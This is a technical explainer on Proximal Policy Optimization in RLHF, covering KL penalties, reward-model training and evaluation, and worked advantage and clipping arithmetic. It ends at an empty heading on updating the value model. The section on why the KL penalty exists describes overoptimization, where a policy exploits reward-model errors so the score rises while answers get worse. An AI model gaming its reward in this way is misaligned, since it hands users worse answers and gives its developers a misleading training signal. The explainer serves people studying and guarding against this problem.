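# Proximal Policy Optimization for language-model alignment: reward signals, policy drift and what the reward score shows

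## What PPO does in language-model fine-tuning

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for them, and PPO adjusts the program to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. Language-model developers use PPO in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process that turns a network trained to predict internet text into an assistant that follows instructions.

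A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Imitating human text teaches it which tokens are likely, but likely tokens don't always make good answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. RLHF adds the missing information by asking people which answers they prefer.

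### The three stages

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in three stages (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score. The higher one answer scores relative to another, the higher the estimated probability that a contractor would prefer it.

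PPO, the third stage, used 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The language model answered the prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the language model to raise the score. The training signal, which people had supplied in the earlier stages, now came from the reward model's predictions of their preferences.

Teams vary the procedure, and can collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the last two stages. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic skipped the supervised stage and started from a model that had been trained to reproduce the effect of a long prompt. But every version has a fixed starting model, which PPO needs.

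### Four networks and one prompt

PPO has to coordinate four networks. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason the method is hard to train and scale up.

| Network | Starts as | During PPO | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the SFT model | changes | the responses |
| Reference model | a copy of the SFT model | frozen | the probabilities against which drift is measured |
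| Reward model | a language model retrained on human comparisons | frozen | one score per finished response |
| Value model (critic) | usually a copy of the reward model | changes | a running prediction of the reward still to come |

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, the policy is the language model being trained. The models used in training need not be the same size. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, reward model and value model of equal size, while Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, both to save computation and because training the larger reward model could be unstable.

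One prompt in Stiennon and colleagues' work is a Reddit post by a 20-year-old who wants tips for his first date, at the beach. The policy generates a summary of the post token by token, and the training code records the probability of each token it chose. The text and these probabilities together are called a rollout. The code then runs the reference model over the same summary to calculate how probable each token would have been before PPO began. The reward model takes the post and the finished summary and returns a score, say 2.0 (the numbers here are invented). The code subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference, say 0.3, which leaves 1.7.

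At each token, the value model has also forecast the summary's reward. The gap between the actual reward and the forecast is called the advantage. If the forecast was about 1.2, the reward was higher than forecast, so PPO makes the summary's tokens somewhat more probable. PPO would make the same tokens less probable if the forecast had been 2.5, because the reward would have fallen short of it. The code also updates the value model to correct its forecasts, then repeats the loop with new prompts.

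For this post, the supervised model's summary mentioned a date at the beach and the question of what to bring. The summary from the policy after PPO added that it was the poster's first date ever and that the pair would cycle there. This is a single example, picked for its brevity, but it shows the kind of change the procedure is supposed to produce.

### Text as a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning developed around games and robots, where an agent observes a state, acts, and reaches a new state. Zheng and colleagues explain how these terms apply to text. The state is the dialogue so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the dialogue with that token added. An episode ends when the policy produces its end-of-text token.

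In the summarisation work, the reward model scored only whole summaries. A forty-token summary might receive a score of 2.0, with no indication of how much each token contributed. The value model is used to spread that score over the tokens. Ouyang and colleagues instead describe their set-up as a "bandit" environment, in which the model responds once to a prompt and the episode ends. Both descriptions fit the same training run, but the token-level one is needed to follow what PPO does inside a response.

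### KL divergence

The drift penalty relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose only two tokens, "yes" and "no", can come next, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats. It would be zero if the two models gave identical probabilities.

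The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the policy and the reference in the same pair gives 0.22. It also grows quickly when the policy often produces something that the reference model almost never does. If the reference gave "yes" a probability of 0.001 and the policy gave it 0.5, the divergence would be about 2.8 nats. The contributions of the tokens add up over a whole response, so fifty tokens that had each shifted as far as in the first example would total nearly 10 nats.

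### What PPO maximises

PPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward score minus a multiple of this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response sampled from the policy, r the reward score, and β a coefficient that the developers set. In practice the code works response by response. It computes the penalised reward, r(x,y) − β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the logarithm averages out to the KL divergence over many samples. The penalty of 0.3 in the beach example would arise from a log-ratio of 6 nats and a β of 0.05. (Ouyang and colleagues added a further term to the objective of their final models, a reward for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because PPO alone had hurt performance on some public benchmarks.)

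The exact solution to this problem has a simple form, and it shows what β does:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring responses. In the two-token case, with a score of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the optimal policy outputs "yes" 73% of the time at β = 1. Lowering β to 0.1, with the same scores and starting model, raises this to more than 99.99%. Nobody can compute the optimal policy directly for a real language model because there are far too many possible responses, so PPO moves towards it by trial and error.

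### Why there is a penalty at all

Training subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from its starting model, because the reward model was fitted to a limited sample of text. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT's reward model were between outputs of supervised models, so its scores were grounded in human judgement for text of roughly that kind. For other text, the score is an extrapolation. PPO cannot distinguish a high score that reflects a good answer from one that reflects a mistake by the reward model, and it will raise the probability of either. If this goes far enough, the result is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

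In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote that a main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In one of their experiments, the policy had to continue passages from novels, and the reward was a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. This reward did not require the continuation to make sense, so the researchers expected unconstrained optimisation to produce incoherent text. When they moved to human judges, they asked them only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues also describe a second use of the penalty, which is to keep the policy exploring by discouraging it from collapsing onto one kind of response.

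Including a KL penalty in the formula does not guarantee that the policy stays close to its reference, and in some runs the penalty may have little effect. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001 and said the term might be "wholly unnecessary". Their divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually deducted at most about 0.1 from the reward. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 between two answers corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%, which is too small to do much to limit drift. Something else must have limited it in those runs, and the length of training is an obvious candidate.

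### From robots to assistants

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. Its main feature is a clipped update that removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one step. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to GPT-2 with a learned reward. After only 5,000 comparisons, human judges preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time, though the summarising models mostly learned to copy sentences. Stiennon and colleagues produced much better summaries by using larger models and supervising the labellers more closely. The labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. InstructGPT extended the method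 from summaries to the full range of requests that customers submitted through OpenAI's interface. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Bai and colleagues followed within weeks, using separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness and retraining their reward models and policies about once a week on fresh comparisons.

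### PPO's place in 2026

One family of simpler alternatives to PPO keeps the reward and the sampling but drops the value model. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the value model is itself a large language model, so training without it takes less memory and fewer processors. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), for example, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. If three answers score 1, 2 and 6, the last has an advantage of 4.5 and the first of −3. The drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same credit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Hugging Face's *Paper Index* traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, also compares answers within a group, and Lambert calls it particularly popular for reasoning tasks. He adds that many developers of reasoning models switch the KL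 penalty off entirely. That makes sense where a program can check the answer, because there is then no learned reward model with errors the policy could exploit.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also removes the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes it as refining the policy through a loss function based on the same statistical model of comparisons used to train reward models. A developer using plain DPO trains on pairs of answers that people have already compared, without a sampling loop or a reward curve to monitor.

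The open-source tools reflect the shift. The trainer list in Hugging Face's *TRL*, a widely used library for this kind of training, marks PPO as experimental but not GRPO or RLOO. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* announcement, the stable part of the library covers SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO, and a method's promotion depends on how heavily people use it relative to the effort of maintaining it. The experimental label is therefore not evidence that PPO trains worse models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page reports a test in which a one-billion-parameter summariser's preference rate rose from 33.0% before PPO to 64.7% after, though the judge was another language model, GPT-4o mini.

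OpenAI and Anthropic described their 2022 methods in detail, including the penalty coefficient in Anthropic's case. There is no comparable public information across the industry about which algorithm trains today's commercial models, how large a penalty it applies or how far the policies move. Even for the original ChatGPT, Lambert writes only that it was "largely known" to have used a variant of PPO. Library defaults are a poor guide to what the leading laboratories run, since a company with its own training code doesn't need them.

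Anyone who runs PPO has to judge how far the reward model's score can stand in for human judgment, because they see the score almost all the time and ask people only occasionally. The same difficulty arises with GRPO and RLOO, which can also optimize a learned reward score. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons and then ran two million training episodes, each scored by the reward model. Scoring each batch adds almost no cost, whereas Bai and colleagues called further human feedback "slow and expensive" and used it sparingly to check their policies during training.

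## Building and checking the reward signal

Labellers compare two answers and pick one, but PPO needs a number for each answer on its own. Most reward models bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},\qquad g=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

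where r is the reward score and g is the gap between the two scores. Only the gap matters. If one summary scores 2.0 and another 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of zero predicts an even split, a gap of 2.0 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3.0 predicts 95%.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work in open code and documented the steps. Their reward model is the supervised model with an added layer that outputs one number, which the code reads at the end-of-text token. Training lowers the pairwise logistic loss:

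$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_c is the answer the labeller chose and y_r the one they rejected. When the two scores differ by 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model assigned to the choice the labeller didn't make, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Suppose 100 labellers judge the pair and 73 of them choose the higher-scoring answer. At a gap of 1.0, the 73 gradients of 0.27 in one direction cancel the 27 gradients of 0.73 in the other, so the gap stops changing.

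The labels don't record how strongly people preferred one answer to the other. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *APLOT* that the standard loss leaves the scores of similar answers too close together. They subtract a margin from the score gap inside the loss, and use a larger margin for pairs that are harder to tell apart. When the gap is 1.0, a margin of 0.5 increases the training push to widen it, from 0.27 to 0.38. They report better reward models, but a gap of 1.0 from a model trained this way no longer means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

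### Scores have no fixed zero

Adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, because both depend only on the differences between scores. The constant could differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine what a score of zero means.

Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four random seeds, and the zero point of the scores varied widely between seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, but the mean score had a standard deviation of 2.4 around an average of 0.9. Reward models of nearly equal accuracy can give very different average scores, so a policy that scores 5 on one isn't necessarily better than a policy that scores 3 on another.

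Comparing scores within one run is safer. The reward model is frozen, so any constant it adds to the scores appears at both the start and the end of the run and cancels in the difference, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

Doubling the reward scores turns a gap of 1.0 between two responses into 2.0, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 73% to 88%. In PPO's objective, doubling the scores is equivalent to halving β, the coefficient of the KL penalty.

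### What happens to the score before PPO receives it

Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset averaged zero, and Huang and colleagues did the same. A developer can instead subtract the average score of the reference model's own answers. The training reward curve then starts near zero, and its height shows the gain in reward score over the supervised fine-tuned model. Either shift moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

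The code normalises each score by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, so that the size of PPO's updates doesn't depend on a particular reward model's units. The normalised curve is a poor record of progress because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which pulls the normalised score back towards zero while the raw score is still climbing. If the code divides the score by a standard deviation of 2 and then subtracts the KL penalty, the penalty counts twice as much against the score as β suggests. Subtracting the penalty first and then dividing the whole reward preserves the balance between score and penalty.

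Huang and colleagues tested a related option called reward whitening, which rescales the spread of rewards in each small batch but keeps their mean. The policy's summaries became shorter, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred them less often.

Clipping limits the score to a fixed range, for example three standard deviations either side of the mean, so that a single extreme score can't dominate an update. But every response that scores above the range then gets the same reward in PPO, and a plot of clipped scores flattens near the upper limit. This flattening is easy to mistake for a sign that learning has finished, so the raw score is worth plotting as well.

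The policy generates up to a fixed number of tokens (53 in Huang and colleagues' work), and some responses reach this limit without an end-of-text token. The reward model learned to score only at that token, so its output for these responses has no clear meaning, and they need separate treatment. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues' code gave each of them a score of −1. Hugging Face's TRL library instead subtracts a fixed amount from the reward model's score.

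Giving a fixed score of −1 to responses that never end only works if the reward model's zero point is sensible, and even then it can still fail on individual prompts. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model gave −1.7 to the human-written summary of a Reddit post and −3.4 to the supervised model's summary. Under the −1 rule, a rambling response to the same post that never ended would have scored higher than both.

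The deduction can also produce an early rise in the curve. Suppose 20% of responses are unfinished and score −1, while the rest average 1.0. The overall mean is 0.6, and it climbs to 1.0 once the policy learns to stop, even if the finished answers are no better than before. TRL logs the number of end-of-text tokens, which helps to distinguish learning to stop from giving better answers.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

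Before training a policy, developers usually test the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen and count how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a main reason this measure is popular is that it requires only preference labels, not the true reward. Huang and colleagues' reward models reached 63%, 67% and 69% at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing.

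Accuracy varied widely around these averages. The smallest model's accuracy ranged from 51% on one numbered batch of comparisons to 77% on another. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the larger two models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77%. GPT-3.5 isn't the standard to meet, but a reward model that beats chance against one judge and falls below it against another has probably learned something narrower than quality.

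Accuracy also doesn't show whether the size of a score gap can be trusted. Bai and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against the gap to check whether the reward model ranks pairs with a gap of 1.0 correctly the predicted 73% of the time. When Huang and colleagues did this, accuracy rose with the gap, as it should, but didn't match the predicted probabilities well.

Public benchmarks apply the accuracy test to standard sets of prompts. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a better and a worse answer to prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because the reward model must pick the one right answer among four, mostly on prompts that no earlier evaluation had used. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the first version. One part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the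 rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another, such as red over green. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six dimensions of preference separately and reports that reward models often struggle to capture several at once.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model is useful if training against it produces a better policy. According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), it is an open question whether accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts this. Several groups have tested the link by training policies against different reward models, including Malik and colleagues; Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*; Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*; and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What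 Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*.

| Study | Training method | Reward models compared | Judge of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | nine public models | people, in 12,190 votes |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17, with varied base models and data | nine benchmark tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | PPO | one design, trained for varying numbers of steps | three other reward models |
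| Razin and colleagues | mainly RLOO | six made for the study, four public models | another reward model |

In the study that used human judges, Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each choose better and worse answers to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, compared the resulting policies. A reward model's accuracy on a separate set of human votes best predicted how well its policy did, with a correlation of about 0.77. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised this to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Among these top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with how well the policies did. Four of the nine policies did no better than the model they started from.

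DPO, however, only uses the order in which the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, while PPO uses the size of the gaps between scores and keeps producing new answers to score. With PPO, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model needed a minimum accuracy on RewardBench 2, above which higher accuracy made little difference to the policy. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 on the benchmark tasks. Weak reward models led to weaker policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model.

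That held only when the reward model and the policy were built from the same base model. Reward models built from a different one often failed to improve the policy at all, including some with top benchmark scores. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The same benchmark was better at predicting results for best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N, like DPO, depends only on the ranking, and its correlation with the benchmark was 0.87 across 113 reward models.

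### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues explain why a good ranking may not be enough for PPO and its relatives. If the policy's usual answers to a prompt all score about the same, the advantages are close to zero and there is little to learn from, even when the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the score over answers that the policy itself would give to a prompt:

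$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose one reward model scores four answers 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, and another scores them −1, 0, 1 and 2. The rankings are identical, but the variances are 0.000125 and 1.25. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to achieve a given improvement. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would raise the variance without adding information, so the researchers put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

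In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a separate reward model as the gold reward, which stood in for true preference. They trained five reward models to imitate it and made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance, and the gold reward rose much more slowly under it than under less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the one deliberately built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and they caution that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the rise in gold reward. Their experiments didn't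 use PPO, though their theory covers the family of methods PPO belongs to.

High reward variance is not enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every starting policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the gold reward didn't rise to match. Someone choosing between the four by their training curves would have picked the wrong one. The more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of gold reward with less drift from the reference policy.

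A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose answers are used in the test. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on answers from an existing dataset. It ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. A second reward model, trained only on the policy's answers, ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. A test on the existing dataset would therefore favour the first model, although it is worse at judging the text PPO will produce.

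Chen and colleagues go further and claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions and rewarded relevance, factuality or completeness. The evidence for a general rule is weak. The three reward models that scored the trained policies had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the best ones used in training (69%, 77% and 70%), so their errors could account for some of the differences. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause but don't test it separately. Score variance is another possible cause for relevance and completeness, where the more successful reward model gave more variable scores, but for factuality its scores were less variable.

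Together, the studies suggest that a reward model needs a minimum level of accuracy, beyond which the spread of its scores and its fit with the policy matter more than further gains in accuracy. This is compatible with a remark in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that a good policy often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. None of the four studies measured human preference after PPO, so this conclusion rests on human votes on DPO policies and automatic judgements of policies trained by reinforcement learning.

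### How often labellers agree

Some of a reward model's apparent errors reflect disagreements between people. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that labellers in a separate group agreed 77% of the time. They cited 73% agreement among researchers on the earlier summarisation project.

When two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on their labels is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreements are spread across pairs. Suppose labellers split 84 to 16 on every pair. Two of them then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a model that always sides with the majority matches a random labeller 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, they again agree 73% of the time, but no model can do better than 73%. A model with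 69% accuracy on such labels is therefore 4 to 15 points below its ceiling, much closer than the 31-point gap to 100% suggests.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that many of the errors fall on close calls. The labellers recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest reward model was right on 80% of pairs at level 1 and 77% at level 9, but only 59% at level 4 and 58% at level 6. Huang and colleagues took level 1 to mean very low confidence and found the high accuracy there puzzling. The scale more likely runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, because the results contain no level 5 and accuracy falls towards the middle from both ends.

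The upper limit on accuracy is less clear for everyday chat. On Frick and colleagues' set of Chatbot Arena votes, with ties removed, the best reward model matched 67% of the votes and the best combination of language-model judges matched 69%. Each vote records one user's opinion of a pair of answers, so we can't tell from them how often a second person would have agreed.

Careless labelling also shrinks the gaps between scores. If labellers accidentally pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, even the clearest pair produces an 80–20 split, and the fitted gap between its scores is about 1.4. Better labelling can therefore increase the spread of the scores as well as their accuracy.

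### A checklist before training

1. Ask several labellers to judge the same few hundred pairs, and work out the range in which the accuracy ceiling lies.
2. Generate answers from the reference model to the prompts that PPO will use, and measure the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons of those answers. Look at the weakest category of prompt as well as the average.
3. Group the pairs by score gap and check that those with a gap near 1.0 come out right about 73% of the time.
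4. Score several of the reference model's answers to each prompt. If they nearly all score the same on a normalised scale, expect slow training.
5. Prefer a reward model with the same base model as the policy and similar training prompts.
6. Centre the scores, then set the end-of-text deduction so that unfinished responses score below almost all finished ones. Keep a log of the raw scores.
7. If more than one candidate is left, run a short PPO trial with each and ask people to compare the answers.

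## Running a PPO update on generated text

In each PPO iteration, the code samples responses to a batch of prompts, scores them, calculates an advantage for each token, takes a few gradient steps that change the policy slightly, and discards the responses. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, each batch held 512 responses and the code took four gradient steps on it. A run of one million responses therefore took about 1,950 iterations and 7,800 gradient steps.

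An invented three-token response illustrates the arithmetic. A user asks what to take to the beach, and the policy generates "Bring", "water" and the end-of-text token. The reward score is 1.2. The example uses the default settings in Hugging Face's TRL library, including a KL coefficient β of 0.05.

### From one score to a reward for each token

For each token, the code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. Suppose the differences are 0.4 for "Bring", −0.1 for "water" and 0.7 for the end-of-text token. Multiplying by β, here 0.05, gives each token's share of the KL penalty: 0.020, −0.005 and 0.035. "Water" gets a small bonus because the policy was slightly less likely than the reference model to choose it.

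The score goes on the last token, because the reward model judged only the finished response. The reward for token t is

$$r_t=-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t\text{ is the last token}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where a_t is the token, s_t is the text before it and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The three rewards are −0.020, 0.005 and 1.165. They add up to 1.15, the penalised reward for the whole response.

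Reinforcement learning for games usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Lambert explains that nearly all RLHF code sets γ to 1 because the score applies to the whole response. With γ at 0.99, the first token of a fifty-token response would receive credit for only 61% of the final score, just because of its position.

### Estimating the advantages

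The value model forecasts the reward still to come before each token. Suppose it forecasts 0.8 from the prompt alone, 0.9 after "Bring" and 1.0 after "Bring water". The temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between one forecast and the next, plus any reward received in between:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

For "Bring", the error is −0.020 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.080. For "water", it is 0.005 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.105. Nothing follows the end-of-text token, so the next forecast is zero and the error is 1.165 + 0 − 1.0 = 0.165.

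The TD error for "Bring" is a poor measure of its advantage if the forecast of 0.9 is wrong. The code could ignore that forecast and wait for the actual rewards, which add up to 1.15, for an advantage of 1.15 − 0.8 = 0.35. But this total also reflects the luck of every token sampled afterwards. Zheng and colleagues describe the choice as one between bias, from relying on the value model, and variance, from adding up many noisy rewards. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

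$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The code calculates the advantages backwards from the last token. With λ at 0.95, the end-of-text token has an advantage of 0.165, "water" has 0.105 + 0.95 × 0.165 = 0.262, and "Bring" has 0.080 + 0.95 × 0.262 = 0.329.

| Token | Reward | Forecast before the token | TD error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring" | −0.020 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.329 |
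| "water" | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.262 |
| end of text | 1.165 | 1.0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

Setting λ to 0 would leave just the TD errors, and setting it to 1 would give 0.35, 0.27 and 0.165, which use the actual rewards all the way to the end. At 0.95, the advantage of "Bring" is close to its λ = 1 value because the response is so short that about 90% of the weight falls on the total of actual rewards. In a 53-token summary, that share drops to 7% for the first token, and most of its advantage comes from how the value model's forecasts changed over the next couple of dozen tokens. The quality of the value model therefore matters much more for long responses than this example suggests.

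*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue. The reward rose with each increase in λ and was highest at λ = 1, which does not use the value model's intermediate forecasts. In this setting, the value model's errors did more harm than the noise it removed would have done.

Before the update, the code usually whitens the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In a batch of only these three tokens, whitening would turn 0.329, 0.262 and 0.165 into 1.14, 0.15 and −1.29. PPO would then make the end-of-text token less likely, even though its original advantage was positive, because that advantage was below the batch average. A real batch contains thousands of tokens, but whitening can still turn a small positive advantage negative. The rest of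 the example uses the unwhitened figures.

### The clipped objective

A basic policy-gradient method changes the model's weights in the direction that makes each token more likely, in proportion to its advantage, and the opposite way when the advantage is negative. It takes one step and then needs new responses, because the old ones came from a policy that no longer exists. Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several steps on the same batch and corrects for the change in the policy with the probability ratio

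$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

where π_θ is the policy as it changes during the update. The denominator is the policy that generated the batch, not the reference model. Every ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step. If "water" had a probability of 0.20 at sampling and the first few steps raise it to 0.26, its ratio becomes 1.3.

Multiplying each advantage by its ratio gives an objective for these repeated steps, but maximising it would reward the policy for pushing the ratio of a good token ever higher. The advantage came from one sampled response and a fallible forecast, which is thin evidence for a large change. PPO therefore uses a clipped objective:

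$$L_t=\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The clip range ε is 0.2 here, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

"Water" has an advantage of 0.262. At a ratio of 1.3, its unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.262 = 0.340 and its clipped term is 1.2 × 0.262 = 0.314. The minimum is 0.314, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero and the objective no longer raises the probability of "water".

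If the advantage is −0.262 instead, the unclipped term is −0.340 and the clipped term is −0.314, so the minimum is −0.340. This unclipped term depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability of "water" back down. A token with a negative advantage can reach a ratio of 1.3 because all tokens share the same weights, and a step meant to adjust one token's probability may also have raised another's.

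PPO takes the minimum because of cases like the one with the negative advantage. If it used the clipped term alone, the objective would be flat at −0.314, and the accidental rise in the ratio would stay uncorrected for the rest of the batch. The minimum removes the gradient only when the ratio has passed the limit in the direction the advantage favours.

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
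|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | raises the probability | raises the probability | no gradient |
| Negative advantage | no gradient | lowers the probability | lowers the probability |

Clipping removes the gradient that would push a token's probability ratio further past the limit, but it doesn't bound how far the policy can drift. Updates for other tokens can still change that token's probability, and a single large step can take the ratio past the limit before any clipping applies.

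The corrective push grows with the ratio, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 could dominate the update. Some libraries add a second limit to prevent this. According to Lambert, the default limit in verl, an open-source training library, is 3.

### Updating the value model

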